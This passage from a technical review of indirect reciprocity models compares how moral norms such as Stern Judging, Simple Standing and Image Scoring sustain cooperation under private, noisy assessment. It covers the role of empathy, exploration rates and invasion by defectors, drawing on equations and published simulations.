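Uchida and Sasaki (2013) first proved this result in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*. They let any fraction of the population watch the same act, so opinions need not be independent, and the calculation needs the probability that three people agree about a fourth. Those terms cancel, and the share of good opinions is again one half. The only exception is when everyone sees every act and nobody makes an assessment error. Reputations are then effectively public, and the share is 1/(1 + e1), or 98% with e1 = 0.02.

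Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, reached the same value with a different method. They assumed that everyone observes every act, and calculated how many people think well of each individual, not just the average. Under Stern Judging, about half the population thinks well of each person, and neither error rate affects this.

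In Morsky and colleagues' equations, ALLC players, ALLD players and discriminators all have a reputation of one half. Reputations therefore don't reflect how players behave, so helping earns no reward and ALLD can easily invade.

### How disagreement spreads

Without errors, everyone could stay good forever. Errors start the disagreement, but egocentric Stern Judging then spreads it even if no more errors occur, so the error rate does not affect the final value as long as it is above zero.

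A discriminator helps recipients they consider good and refuses those they consider bad. An egocentric observer approves if they would have done the same, given their own opinion of the recipient. Without errors, a discriminator therefore gets a good label exactly when they and the observer agree about the recipient.

Suppose nearly all opinions are good, but Dan wrongly thinks badly of Emma. If Dan is a donor and refuses to help Emma, observers who think well of her condemn him. If he is an observer and sees someone else help her, he condemns the helper. Because a bad opinion can create others in both ways, the number of bad opinions roughly doubles with each round of assessment while they are rare. The growth stops only when half of all opinions are bad. By then, donors and observers often think badly of the same recipient, and observers who share the donor's bad opinion approve of a refusal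 to help.

Under Simple Standing, Dan's refusal still costs him his good reputation, but he doesn't condemn people who help Emma. Each bad opinion leads to about one new one instead of two. Fresh errors keep adding to the total, and only the cases where two people share a bad opinion reduce it. When both error rates equal e, the solution is

g = 1/(1 + √(2e)) at E = 0, and g = 1/(1 + 2e) at E = 1.

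Because of the square root, even small errors matter a good deal. At e = 0.02, the share of bad opinions is about 4% with full empathy and 17% without. At e = 0.001, the error rate Pacheco and colleagues used, it is 0.2% with full empathy and 4% without. Fewer errors therefore lower the share in a Simple Standing population, but in a Stern Judging population without empathy it stays at one half.

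Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, provide a check on this reasoning. In their model, reputations and help can take any value from 0 to 1, and observers use their own opinions. They calculated whether a small disturbance grows in a population where everyone starts out fully good. Their measure, Q, is negative if the disturbance dies out. For Stern Judging, Q = 1, so disturbances grow. For Simple Standing, Q = 0, which is on the boundary between growing and dying out.

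Uchida and Sasaki describe the difference in terms of whether disagreements get repaired. If two observers under Stern Judging disagree about a recipient, they will also disagree about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses, unless one of them makes a mistake. Krellner and Han point out that under Simple Standing and Image Scoring, both observers approve of a donor who helps, which restores agreement about the donor.

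Suppose two egocentric Stern Judging observers watch the same acts, start out agreeing about everyone, and each mislabel donors 2% of the time. After everybody has acted once, they disagree about 4% of people. After eight or nine rounds, they disagree about a quarter of people, and the figure keeps rising towards one half.

Uchida and Sasaki's simulation shows the same process in a population of 100 people who all start out good. Nearly everyone saw each act, and the assessment error was 1%. After 50 acts, people still mostly agreed on who was good and who was bad. After 5,000 acts, an average of 50 per person, the pattern of opinions looked random.

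### What partial empathy changes

An observer who adopts the donor's view avoids both of the mistakes Dan's opinion can cause. With empathy E, a bad opinion leads to about 2(1 − E) new bad opinions under Stern Judging and 1 − E under Simple Standing. If errors are very rare, nearly all opinions under Stern Judging are good when E is above 0.5. Below 0.5, the share of good opinions is 1/(2(1 − E)), or two-thirds at E = 0.25. With 2% errors the change is more gradual, as the table shows.

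Stern Judging at E = 0.5 has the same equation as Simple Standing at E = 0, so 0.833 appears twice in the table. In both cases, half of the donors who disagree with the observer about the recipient get a good label on average. Under Stern Judging at E = 0.5, the observer is equally likely to judge such a donor by the donor's view or by their own. Under Simple Standing at E = 0, an egocentric observer approves of the donors who help and condemns those who refuse, and these two kinds of disagreement are equally common.

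More generally, Simple Standing at any level of empathy E has the same equation as Stern Judging at (1 + E)/2. In a population of discriminators, leniency towards people who help the bad therefore has the same effect as raising empathy halfway from E to 1.

### Image Scoring's low value

Empathy does not affect Image Scoring, but the norm's value of 0.338 depends on the kinds of error in the model. Under this norm, discriminators get a good label when they meet someone they consider good and a bad label when they meet someone they consider bad, so labels pass from recipients to donors. Failed attempts to help turn good labels into bad ones, but bad labels become good only when observers mistakenly approve of a refusal.

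If observers become ten times more accurate, with e2 falling from 0.02 to 0.002, the share of good opinions falls from 34% to 8%, because fewer mistakes restore lost reputations. If intended help never fails, the share is exactly one half.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki also found an average of one half for Image Scoring, because in their model a donor who means to refuse is as likely to help by accident as a donor who means to help is to fail. Half the people then have a good reputation with nearly everyone, and the other half with almost no one. Stern Judging gives the same average, but with opinion split about each individual. Simple Standing still had the highest average of the four norms and Shunning the lowest, so this part of the ranking doesn't depend on which errors the model allows or on whether observers see the same act.

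### A puzzle about leniency

When everyone is a discriminator, no norm produces a larger share of good opinions than Simple Standing, at any level of empathy and with any error rates below one half. This is because Simple Standing labels a donor bad only for refusing to help a good recipient, and the other three norms also label that refusal bad. Image Scoring does badly, with at most half of opinions good, whereas Stern Judging always produces at least half.

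Yet Radzvilavicius and colleagues concluded that Image Scoring produces the most cooperation when observers have no empathy. They reached that conclusion by letting people change strategy, so that ALLC and ALLD players could invade. A population of only discriminators contains nobody who would exploit a lenient norm, so the equations for it leave out the benefit of a norm that keeps defectors out.

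## Simulations in which people can change strategy

When people can change strategy, the norms rank differently than they do in a population of discriminators. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that when empathy was high, Stern Judging produced the most cooperation, followed by Simple Standing and then Image Scoring. As empathy fell towards zero, Image Scoring produced the most cooperation and Stern Judging did poorly. Shunning produced the least cooperation at every level of empathy.

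They used equations for an infinitely large population to find where the mix of strategies settles if chance plays no part. They also simulated populations of 100 people to measure how much people help each other over a long period in which chance and experimentation keep changing the mix.

### How strategies spread

The equations are replicator equations, in which a strategy becomes more common if it earns more than the population average and less common if it earns less. If f is a strategy's share of the population and Π its payoff, then

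rate of change of f = f × (Π − average payoff).

As before, x is the share of ALLC players and z the share of discriminators. Let gx, gy and gz be the shares of good opinions about ALLC players, ALLD players and discriminators, and let g be the average over everyone. The payoffs are

ALLC: (1 − e1)[b(x + z gx) − c]

ALLD: (1 − e1)b(x + z gy)

DISC: (1 − e1)[b(x + z gz) − cg].

Everyone receives help from all ALLC players and from the discriminators who consider them good. ALLC players give up c at every encounter, discriminators do so only when they meet someone they consider good, and ALLD players never do. The equations assume that reputations settle before anyone changes strategy.

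An early version of the paper by Radzvilavicius and colleagues used g² for the probability that two people both think well of a third. Martin Nowak, one of the paper's reviewers, spotted that this is wrong when strategies differ in reputation. For example, if half the population plays ALLC and half plays ALLD under Image Scoring, ALLC players have a good reputation with 96% of people and ALLD players with 2%, so g is 0.49 and g² is 0.24. But two people both think well of a randomly chosen third person 46% of the time, because they usually agree on who the helpers are. In their published reply, Radzvilavicius and colleagues report that correcting the mistake left the results largely unchanged.

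### Newcomers among discriminators

The payoffs in this table are calculated from the equations, with b = 5, c = 1 and both error rates at 0.02. Everyone is a discriminator except one newcomer.

| Norm and empathy | DISC | ALLC newcomer | ALLD newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging, E = 0 | 1.96 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Stern Judging, E = 1 | 3.77 | 3.55 | 0.28 |
| Simple Standing, E = 0 | 3.27 | 3.74 | 0.88 |
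| Simple Standing, E = 1 | 3.77 | 3.73 | 0.28 |
| Image Scoring, any E | 1.32 | 3.73 | 0.10 |
| Shunning, E = 0 | 0.08 | −0.79 | 0.10 |
| Shunning, E = 1 | 1.32 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Under Stern Judging at E = 0, every player's reputation is one half, so discriminators help an ALLD player as often as they help each other, and the ALLD player avoids the cost of helping. This is true of any mixture of strategies, so the population always ends up with only ALLD players.

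A little empathy is enough to change this. Discriminators can keep out a rare ALLD player if

b(gz − gy) > cg,

meaning that the extra help they receive is worth more than the help they give. Under Stern Judging, this requires about 56% of opinions to be good, which happens once E is above about 0.11. Shunning needs an E of about 0.19, but the discriminators it protects help each other in only 2% of encounters at that point.

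Defectors can return if players who always cooperate (ALLC) replace too many discriminators. At full empathy, discriminators keep ALLC newcomers out under both Stern Judging and Simple Standing because the newcomers earn less, by 0.215 under Stern Judging and 0.04 under Simple Standing.

Under both norms, ALLC players lose 0.04 by helping the few people with bad reputations. Under Stern Judging, they lose another 0.18 because helping a bad recipient damages their own reputation, so they receive less help. About 92.5% of opinions about them are good under this norm, compared with 96.2% for discriminators. Under Simple Standing, both figures are 96.2%.

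Peña and colleagues proved a general version of this result for public reputations. When intended help never fails, residents have good reputations more often than every kind of mutant if and only if the norm is consistent with the residents' strategy, as Stern Judging is with the discriminator strategy. In the running example, the 0.18 comes from that consistency.

The margin under Stern Judging also grows as ALLC spreads, because more people then have bad reputations. It reaches about 0.28 when discriminators have fallen to 21% of the population and everyone else plays ALLC. Under Simple Standing, the margin stays at 0.04.

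### Where the population settles

At E = 0, a population of discriminators under Simple Standing can't keep ALLC out. Discriminators sometimes refuse a recipient whom the observer considers good, and lose their reputation for it. ALLC players never intend to refuse anyone, so they receive more help. As they spread, there are fewer discriminators left to withhold help from people with bad reputations, and a good reputation becomes less valuable. The two strategies earn the same when

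bz(gx − gz) = c(1 − g).

The left side is the help that discriminators miss out on because of their worse reputation, and the right side is what they save by refusing to help people.

At E = 0, this balance occurs when about 22% of the population are discriminators and the rest play ALLC. Empathy makes unfair judgements of discriminators less common, so their share rises to 45% at E = 0.5 and reaches 100% at about E = 0.78.

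Image Scoring leads to almost the same mixture at every level of empathy. ALLC spreads among discriminators until discriminators make up only 21.3% of the population, a share given by c/[b(ε − e2)]. Jiang and colleagues found the same difference between the norms in their model, which includes the ordinary donation game as a special case. In that game, ALLC players and discriminators can settle into a stable mixture under Image Scoring, but not under Simple Standing or Shunning. Their result for Simple Standing matches the calculation here at full empathy.

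The resulting cooperation rates, also by arithmetic, are as follows. A zero means that only the all-ALLD population is stable.

| Cooperation at the stable state | E = 0 | E = 0.25 | E = 0.5 | E = 0.75 | E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 0% | 63% | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| Simple Standing | 97% | 97% | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Image Scoring | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Shunning | 0% | 3% | 4% | 7% | 33% |

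Image Scoring does very well when people can change strategy, because nearly four-fifths of the settled population are ALLC players, who help everyone. In a population of discriminators, people help in only 33% of encounters under the same norm. Even at full empathy, Image Scoring gives a higher average payoff than Stern Judging (3.88 compared with 3.77). Simple Standing does slightly worse as empathy rises, because discriminators, who refuse to help some people, replace some of the ALLC players.

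However, these generous mixtures are barely protected against defectors. Under Simple Standing at E = 0, a new ALLD player earns only about 0.007 less than everyone else, who earn 3.88. According to the formulas, in a population of 100, ALLD earns less than the others when there are 23 discriminators but more when there are 22.

Under Image Scoring, all three strategies earn the same payoff when exactly 21.3% of the population are discriminators, however the other 78.7% divide between ALLC and ALLD. ALLD players can therefore replace ALLC players by chance, because selection does not act against the change. Selection keeps returning the share of discriminators to 21.3% until ALLD players make up about 52% of the population, by which time the cooperation rate has fallen to about a third. Beyond that point, a small disturbance can lead the whole population to adopt ALLD.

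### How many discriminators cooperation needs

A population of only ALLD players is stable under all four norms, so whether cooperation develops depends on the starting mix of strategies. The starting mixes that lead to a stable state form its basin of attraction. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that the basin of the cooperative state grows with empathy under Stern Judging, Simple Standing and Shunning, but doesn't change under Image Scoring.

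In a population with only discriminators and ALLD players, discriminators earn more than ALLD players and take over if their share is above a minimum, at least until ALLC appears. Solving the payoff equations for this minimum share gives the following.

| Discriminators needed to beat ALLD | E = 0 | E = 0.25 | E = 0.5 | E = 0.75 | E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | impossible | 59% | 36% | 26% | 21% |
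| Simple Standing | 36% | 30% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| Image Scoring | 21% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Shunning | impossible | 79% | 41% | 28% | 21% |

The four norms have the same threshold at full empathy, and it matches the result Sasaki and colleagues derived for public reputations. The threshold also applies when ALLC players are present. Under Stern Judging, Simple Standing and Shunning at E = 1, discriminators earn more than both other strategies whenever they make up more than 21.3% of the population, so they eventually take over. If all starting mixtures of the three strategies are equally likely, discriminators take over from at least 62% of them.

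A large basin does not guarantee much help, though. Under Shunning the basin is also 62%, but the discriminators who take over help each other only a third of the time.

The table also doesn't show how hard it is to reach the threshold from a population of defectors. Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, defectors can get good reputations by refusing to help people with bad reputations. If everyone is a defector, half of all opinions are good, whatever the level of empathy. A lone discriminator therefore helps about half the people they meet and gets nothing back, losing 0.49 per encounter. Under Image Scoring and Shunning, only 2% of opinions about defectors are good, so a lone discriminator helps almost no one and loses only 0.02, which makes discriminators much more likely to build up by chance.

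### What happened in the simulations

Each simulated population had 100 people, all with the same norm and the same level of empathy. They started with random strategies and random opinions of each other. In each generation, everyone had a chance to donate to everyone else. Each observer then picked one of each donor's acts at random and judged the donor on it.

After the judging, two randomly chosen people compared payoffs, and one copied the other's strategy with probability

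1/(1 + exp(−w[Π1 − Π0])),

where Π1 is the payoff of the person who might be copied, Π0 is the payoff of the person who might copy, and w, the strength of selection, was 1. Equal payoffs give a probability of one half, and a larger payoff makes copying more likely. Finally, each person switched to a random strategy with a small probability μ, the exploration rate. Radzvilavicius and colleagues averaged the cooperation rate over 150,000 generations in 50 separate populations for each setting.

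The average cooperation rate rose from near zero to near one as empathy increased. In *Empathy is the secret ingredient that makes cooperation and civilization possible*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, the lead researcher says the work began with a discouraging result. When people disagreed about reputations and judged only from their own perspective, cooperation "almost vanished" under most norms. It recovered when he and his colleagues added empathy.

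At low empathy, Simple Standing and Stern Judging both produce less cooperation than Image Scoring according to the paper's main text, while Simple Standing and Image Scoring both produce more than Stern Judging according to the figure caption. Both descriptions are correct if Image Scoring produces the most cooperation, followed by Simple Standing and then Stern Judging. The paper's discussion is consistent with this order, describing Image Scoring as the dominant norm in egocentric societies.

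The long-run average depends on how much people help while cooperation lasts, how long it lasts, and how quickly it returns after a collapse. Ranking norms by this average can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the cooperation rate at the stable state, where no norm has a higher rate than Image Scoring.

At high empathy, the norms probably differ mainly in how long cooperation lasts. Under Stern Judging, selection removes ALLC players fairly strongly, so most people remain discriminators and defectors have nobody to exploit. Under Simple Standing, selection against ALLC is about a fifth as strong, so ALLC can spread by chance. Under Image Scoring, selection favours ALLC until there are only just enough discriminators to stop defectors from spreading. The extra 3% of cooperation at Image Scoring's stable state adds little to welfare if the population often leaves that state.

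At E = 0, cooperation has no stable state under Stern Judging, which explains the norm's poor result. The calculations also suggest that Image Scoring overtakes Simple Standing because cooperation recovers more easily after a collapse. Both norms have a stable state with 97% cooperation and almost no protection against defectors, so cooperation probably collapses fairly often under either. It can restart once 21% of people are discriminators under Image Scoring, compared with 36% under Simple Standing. People also lose almost nothing by becoming discriminators under Image Scoring while defectors are in the majority, whereas discriminators under Simple Standing lose heavily until they reach the 36% threshold.

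Image Scoring's advantage in an egocentric population therefore comes from how easily discriminators can establish themselves among defectors, and has little to do with how accurate its assessments are. If a population reached the cooperative state and nobody ever tried a new strategy, Simple Standing would give the same welfare as Image Scoring.

### How often people experiment

The gaps between norms shrink as people try random strategies more often. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that a higher exploration rate reduced cooperation under Stern Judging and Simple Standing when empathy was high, and increased it when empathy was low. At the highest rate they tested, μ = 0.01, the four norms produced nearly the same average cooperation, and empathy made almost no difference.

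In his review, Nowak questioned this result because the submitted figure showed a cooperation rate of about 40% for Stern Judging at E = 0, whereas earlier studies of private reputations had found almost no cooperation. He also noted that empathy seemed to help only when exploration was extremely rare. Radzvilavicius and colleagues replied that at μ = 0.01 chance dominates, and the population moves freely between cooperation and defection. The earlier studies had assumed that exploration almost never happens.

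In each generation of the simulations, one person considers copying another's strategy. Then each of the 100 people switches to a random strategy with probability 0.01, so there is on average one random switch per generation. Random switches are therefore as common as opportunities to copy someone else.

If people only switched strategies at random, the three strategies would be equally common, and the payoff equations would give a cooperation rate of 49% for Stern Judging at E = 0. Across the four norms, the rate would range from about 34% for Shunning to about 57% for Simple Standing. The 40% that Nowak noticed is therefore weak evidence that egocentric Stern Judging supports any cooperation. One would expect about that rate if selection favoured defectors while random switching kept some cooperation going by supplying ALLC players and discriminators.

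Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2016), in *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates*, had already varied the exploration rate when reputations were public. They simulated 50 people, with rates from 1/50,000 to 1. As the rate increased, cooperation rose under Image Scoring and, in most cases, under Simple Standing, and fell slightly under Stern Judging and Shunning. Stern Judging still produced the most cooperation overall. At the highest rates, cooperation approached 50% under all the norms.

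The proposed explanation is that exploration disturbs whichever state a population would otherwise stay in. Under Stern Judging, the population usually stays in a highly cooperative state, so disturbing it does harm. Under Image Scoring and Simple Standing, the population can get stuck with only defectors, and exploration helps it escape by introducing discriminators.

The two studies seem to disagree about Simple Standing at full empathy, where it should behave as it does when reputations are public. Exploration helped it in one study and harmed it in the other, but the same value of μ means different things in the two studies. In Santos and colleagues' simulations, one person at a time either explores, with probability μ, or considers copying someone. At μ = 0.01, copying opportunities are 99 times as common as random switches. The two are equally common at μ = 0.5, where learning from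 others has already lost much of its influence. The highest rate in the empathy study corresponds more closely to μ = 0.5 in Santos and colleagues' model than to μ = 0.01.

The ranking reversal therefore occurs only in populations where people mostly learn from those who do better and only occasionally experiment. If people often change strategy at random, the choice of norm makes little difference to welfare.

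### Helping only the bad

Santos and colleagues included the strategy of helping only the bad, which the empathy study leaves out, and found that it can become common. Under Stern Judging with rare exploration, their populations spent most of the time in one of two highly cooperative states, with either everyone a discriminator or everyone helping only the bad.

The reverse strategy works because Stern Judging treats the two labels symmetrically. If everyone has a bad reputation and everyone helps the bad, each donor earns another bad label and so continues to receive help. People help as often as they would if everyone had a good reputation and helped the good. Santos and colleagues suggest that separate societies with the same norm could reach full cooperation under opposite conventions.

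A fully empathetic population has the same equations as one with public reputations, so the three-strategy model omits one of Stern Judging's two routes to cooperation when E = 1. Including that route could strengthen the case for Stern Judging at high empathy. It would not help at E = 0, where reputations carry no information about behaviour and reversing the response to them makes no difference.

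Radzvilavicius and colleagues also ran simulations in which each person had one probability of helping good recipients and another of helping bad ones. Each probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the reverse strategy was possible. Stern Judging again produced the most cooperation at high empathy and performed poorly without empathy, so the main result doesn't depend on allowing only three strategies.

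### Defectors who think badly of everyone

A more serious objection is that defectors (ALLD players) in the model form opinions by the same norm as everyone else, even though they never act on them. Nowak suggested a test in which ALLD players think badly of everyone and ALLC players think well of everyone, so that their opinions match their behaviour. Radzvilavicius and colleagues did not run it, but replied that such defectors might not succeed, because observers still apply their own norm and could condemn a refusal to help a bad person.

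That is true of Image Scoring and Shunning. But under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, fully empathetic observers excuse these defectors, as they would excuse a donor who lied about having a low opinion of every recipient. At E = 1, a single defector of this kind among discriminators has a good reputation with 98% of people and earns 4.80, while everyone else earns 3.77. ALLD players who form opinions by the shared norm earn 0.28.

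With b = 5 and 2% errors, the equations imply that these defectors can invade a population of discriminators under Stern Judging when E is above about 0.74 or below about 0.25. Between those values, discriminators can keep out both kinds of defector, because most opinions are good and observers still judge often enough from their own point of view.

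## Tests of private judgement without empathy

Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that Stern Judging fails when observers rely on their own opinions, and that Image Scoring is the best replacement. Other models support the first finding but not the second. Simple Standing matches or beats Image Scoring in several of them, and in one, both do worse than Staying (L7 of the leading eight), which the empathy study left out. None of these models includes empathy, but in all of them observers judge a donor by their own view of the recipient, so the models describe a population at E = 0.

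### Whether observers watch the same act

Models of private reputations differ in how many people watch each act. In the empathy study, each observer judges a donor on an act picked at random, so two observers have usually seen different acts. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai assumed in a 2018 paper on "solitary observation" that exactly one person watches each act. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki explain that this assumption is appealing because modellers don't have to calculate how often several observers share an opinion. In their own 2022 model, everybody watches every act, and people disagree only because they make independent assessment errors.

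The choice doesn't affect the average under Stern Judging or Image Scoring. Under Stern Judging, Uchida and Sasaki's result that half of all opinions are good holds however many people watch. Under Image Scoring, the choice has no effect because observers ignore what they think of the recipient.

It matters a great deal under Simple Standing. If intended help never fails and everyone is a discriminator, the equation for E = 0 gives

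bad opinions / good opinions = √(e2/(1 − e2))

when observers watch different acts. When they all watch the same act, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas give a share of bad opinions close to 2e2 for small errors.

| Share of bad opinions under Simple Standing | e2 = 0.001 | e2 = 0.02 | e2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers watch different acts | 3.1% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Everyone watches the same act | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18% |

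Suppose a donor wrongly thinks badly of a recipient and refuses to help. If everyone is watching, nearly everyone condemns the donor at once. Other people then refuse to help the donor, but they don't suffer for it, because the onlookers also think badly of the donor and consider the refusal justified. The damage spreads no further than the donor and lasts only until they next help someone, which everybody sees and approves.

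If only one person is watching, only that observer thinks badly of the donor. When the two meet, the observer refuses to help, and whoever witnesses this refusal probably thinks well of the donor and so condemns the observer. Bad opinions can keep passing from one person to another in this way.

Simultaneous observation therefore concentrates bad opinions on a few people. With an assessment error rate of 2%, about 96% of a Simple Standing population is in good standing with 98% of the others, while about 2% of people are in good standing with almost nobody. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki point out that these few have worse reputations than anyone in a Stern Judging population, where about half the population thinks well of each person, even though Simple Standing is the more lenient norm.

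The difference between the two kinds of observation comes from how much people's opinions agree. Seeing fewer acts is not necessarily harmful in itself, as Kim and Murase (2025) showed for public reputations in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*. If the community sees only a fraction q of all acts, a reputation lasts 1/q times as long and is worth that much more, but any one act is q times as likely to affect it. The two effects cancel, so the conditions for stable cooperation don't change. Lee and colleagues found much the same in their model of private, continuous reputations, where missed observations mainly affected how quickly opinions settled.

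### Tolerant norms with about one witness

*Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) simulated 100 people who each had a 1% chance of seeing any given act, so an act had one witness on average. A donor who helped lost c = 1 and the recipient gained b = 3. Both error rates were 3%. Each generation lasted 100,000 donation games, and only the last 10,000 counted towards payoffs, so that reputations had time to settle. After each generation, everyone could copy somebody else's strategy, and each person switched to a random one with probability 0.001.

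Every run started with discriminators only, and each norm had 100 runs. A run counted as stable if ALLD players made up less than half of the population after 100 generations. The cooperation rates are averages over only the runs in which players helped more than half the time.

| Norm | Private: stable runs | Private: cooperation | Public: stable runs | Public: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
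| Stern Judging | 9% | 51% | 100% | 94% |
| Simple Standing | 77% | 93% | 100% | 94% |
| Image Scoring | 72% | 96% | 75% | 90% |
| Shunning | 35% | none above half | 100% | 56% |
| Staying | 97% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

Simple Standing survived in slightly more runs than Image Scoring, but people helped slightly less in the runs where it survived. The difference in survival was five runs in a hundred, which could easily be chance. If the runs that collapsed had no cooperation, average cooperation would be almost the same under both norms, at about 71% for Simple Standing and 69% for Image Scoring. In separate runs of up to 500 generations, however, Okada and colleagues found that cooperation lasted longer under Simple Standing than under Image Scoring, and longest under Staying.

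Staying works well because defectors can hardly ever earn a good label. A defector who refuses to help a bad recipient keeps the same reputation, instead of gaining a good one as under Simple Standing and Stern Judging. Okada and colleagues estimated the chance that cooperation would emerge from every possible starting mixture of the three strategies. The chance averaged 76% under Staying and 33% under Simple Standing. Discriminators had to make up roughly 15% of the population under Staying and 40% under Simple Standing.

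The "boost" to social welfare in the paper's title comes from ALLC players, who help everybody and spread among discriminators when reputations are private. In runs that began with half ALLC players and half discriminators, the average payoff under Staying and Simple Standing was higher with private reputations than with public ones, provided b was more than about twice c and random switching was rare. The payoff equations predict this mixture of players at E = 0, and they also predict that its cooperation can collapse. With public reputations, players helped slightly less under these two norms, but cooperation never collapsed in the hundred runs.

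These results are more consistent with those of Radzvilavicius and colleagues than they first appear. Every run in the table starts with discriminators, so the stability figures measure how long cooperation lasts and almost nothing about how easily it returns after a collapse. Easier recovery is probably why Image Scoring has an advantage in the empathy study's much longer runs.

### Keeping out newcomers when everyone watches

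In 2023, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested which norms can keep out other norms when everybody watches every act. All players were discriminators, but a newcomer could judge by any of the 16 norms that use the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. A norm passed if a rare newcomer using any of the other 15 would earn less than the residents. They left out execution errors and varied e2 and b/c.

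Only three norms ever passed. One judges everybody bad, which amounts to always defecting (ALLD). Shunning passed only for a narrow range of payoffs, and people then helped each other about as often as they made assessment errors. Simple Standing passed with a cooperation rate of about 1 − 2e2. Image Scoring and Stern Judging never passed.

Simple Standing is stable only for some ratios of b to c. With 10% assessment errors, it is stable when b is three times c, but Image Scoring can invade when b is 1.1 times c, and a norm that judges everybody good can invade when b is 20 times c. The range of stable ratios widens as errors become rarer.

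*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* seems to contradict this. It tested the leading eight against true ALLC and ALLD players. As assessment errors become very rare, Simple Standing resists invasion by ALLC only if b is less than twice c. In the running example, b is five times c, so ALLC can invade.

The two results differ because they involve different newcomers. Someone who judges everybody good still makes assessment errors, and so refuses to help a few people by mistake. Those refusals damage their reputation about as much as a discriminator's refusals do, so they gain almost nothing. An ALLC player, by contrast, always intends to help. If intended help never fails, only a fraction e2 of the population thinks badly of an ALLC player, compared with about 2e2 for a discriminator. ALLC players therefore receive an extra e2 × b, while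 discriminators save 2e2 × c by refusing the people they think badly of. These two advantages are equal when b = 2c.

When b is larger, ALLC doesn't take over, because with rare errors ALLC and discriminators earn the same once discriminators make up c/(b − c) of the population, or 25% in the running example.

This mixture resembles the one at E = 0 in the empathy study, where discriminators made up 22%, but it is far better protected against ALLD players. With 2% assessment errors and no execution errors, a new ALLD player earns about 0.24 less than everyone else if all observers watch the same act. The difference is less than 0.01 if they watch different acts. Of the two norms, only Simple Standing has a cooperative state that selection protects. Under Image Scoring, payoffs depend only on average reputations, so ALLD players can still drift in even when all observers watch the same act.

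The same paper divides the leading eight into three groups by how observers treat a donor who helps a bad recipient.

- If a good donor stays good (L1, L3, L4 and L7), two observers who disagree about the recipient still agree about the donor. Cooperation is nearly complete when errors are rare, but ALLC can invade once b is more than twice c.
- If a good donor becomes bad but a bad one becomes good (L2 and L5), some disagreements spread before they die out. People help about 80% of the time, and the norms keep ALLC out over a wider range of payoffs.
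- If every such donor becomes bad (L6, Stern Judging, and L8, Judging), people help half the time or less. ALLD always invades Stern Judging, and it invades Judging unless b is at least five to ten times c.

Condemning good donors who help bad recipients made Stern Judging robust when reputations were public, but with private judgement the same verdict spreads disagreement.

### All moral rules, with few witnesses

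In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, Perret, Krellner and Han ran a similar test for the case where only a few people see each act. They also let observers use the donor's previous reputation, and combined every such norm with every way of treating good and bad recipients. After removing duplicates that only swap the labels "good" and "bad", they had 258 strategies, including ALLC and ALLD, and tested each against all the others. They checked their equations against simulations of 100 people with one observer per act.

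Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies resisted every newcomer, whether 10%, 50% or 90% of opinions were good at the start. One of them, called "standing", makes the same judgements as Simple Standing and is stable whenever b is greater than c. Image Scoring isn't among the 15 and would be stable only if everybody began with a perfect reputation.

In all 15 successful strategies, a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good. This rules out Stern Judging but not Staying, which fails because, without errors, the share of good opinions stays constant, so a population that starts with disagreements never resolves them. All 15 successful strategies raise that share to 100%.

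When Perret and colleagues added errors of 5%, every cooperative strategy failed and only ALLD remained stable. Their strict test partly explains why this result looks much bleaker than Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's. A strategy fails if any newcomer does slightly better than the residents, even if the newcomer is very cooperative and would settle into a stable mixture with them. Simple Standing would fail for this reason at E = 0 in the empathy study, although people in the resulting mixture help 97% of the time. Perret and colleagues acknowledge that strategies failing their test could still be common in a real population, where selection is weaker and chance plays a part.

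### Displacing defectors

The most pessimistic results come from simulations in which a norm has to spread among defectors. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) introduced this setting, and *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) used it as a baseline. In this setting, 50 players choose between ALLC, ALLD and one of the leading eight, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each player sees an act with probability 0.9 and mistakes help for refusal, or refusal for help, with probability 0.05. New strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over the population or dies out before the next arrives.

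Only Consistent Standing (L2) was in use more than half the time. Standing (L1) was in use 30% of the time and Staying 24%, and defectors dominated in both cases. Simple Standing, Stern Judging and the other three hardly evolved.

Simple Standing thus does badly here even though nearly everyone watches the same acts, the condition under which Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found it stable. They attribute the disagreement to the different criteria. They started with a population that already used the norm and checked whether rare newcomers did worse. Hilbe and colleagues calculated how often each strategy takes over from each of the others when chance plays a part, so a norm also has to be able to replace ALLD.

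Simple Standing is very hard to establish among defectors, because a lone discriminator helps about half of the defectors they meet and gets nothing back. These simulations didn't test Image Scoring because it isn't one of the leading eight, but it would probably be much easier to establish, since a lone discriminator under that norm helps hardly any defectors.

The ranking of Image Scoring and Simple Standing at E = 0 therefore depends on the situation. Image Scoring does better when cooperation often collapses and has to start again among defectors, as in the long simulations of Radzvilavicius and colleagues. Simple Standing does at least as well when cooperation already exists and the question is how long it will last, and clearly better when many people watch the same act. The 2019 ranking holds under its own assumptions but is not a general ranking of norms for populations without empathy.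 Stern Judging performs badly in all of these models.

### Generosity

If disagreements cause the damage, a little generosity might limit it. Schmid and colleagues tested two kinds, both of which leave observers judging by their own opinions. With assessment generosity, an observer who would normally give a bad label sometimes gives a good one. With action generosity, a donor who would normally refuse sometimes helps.

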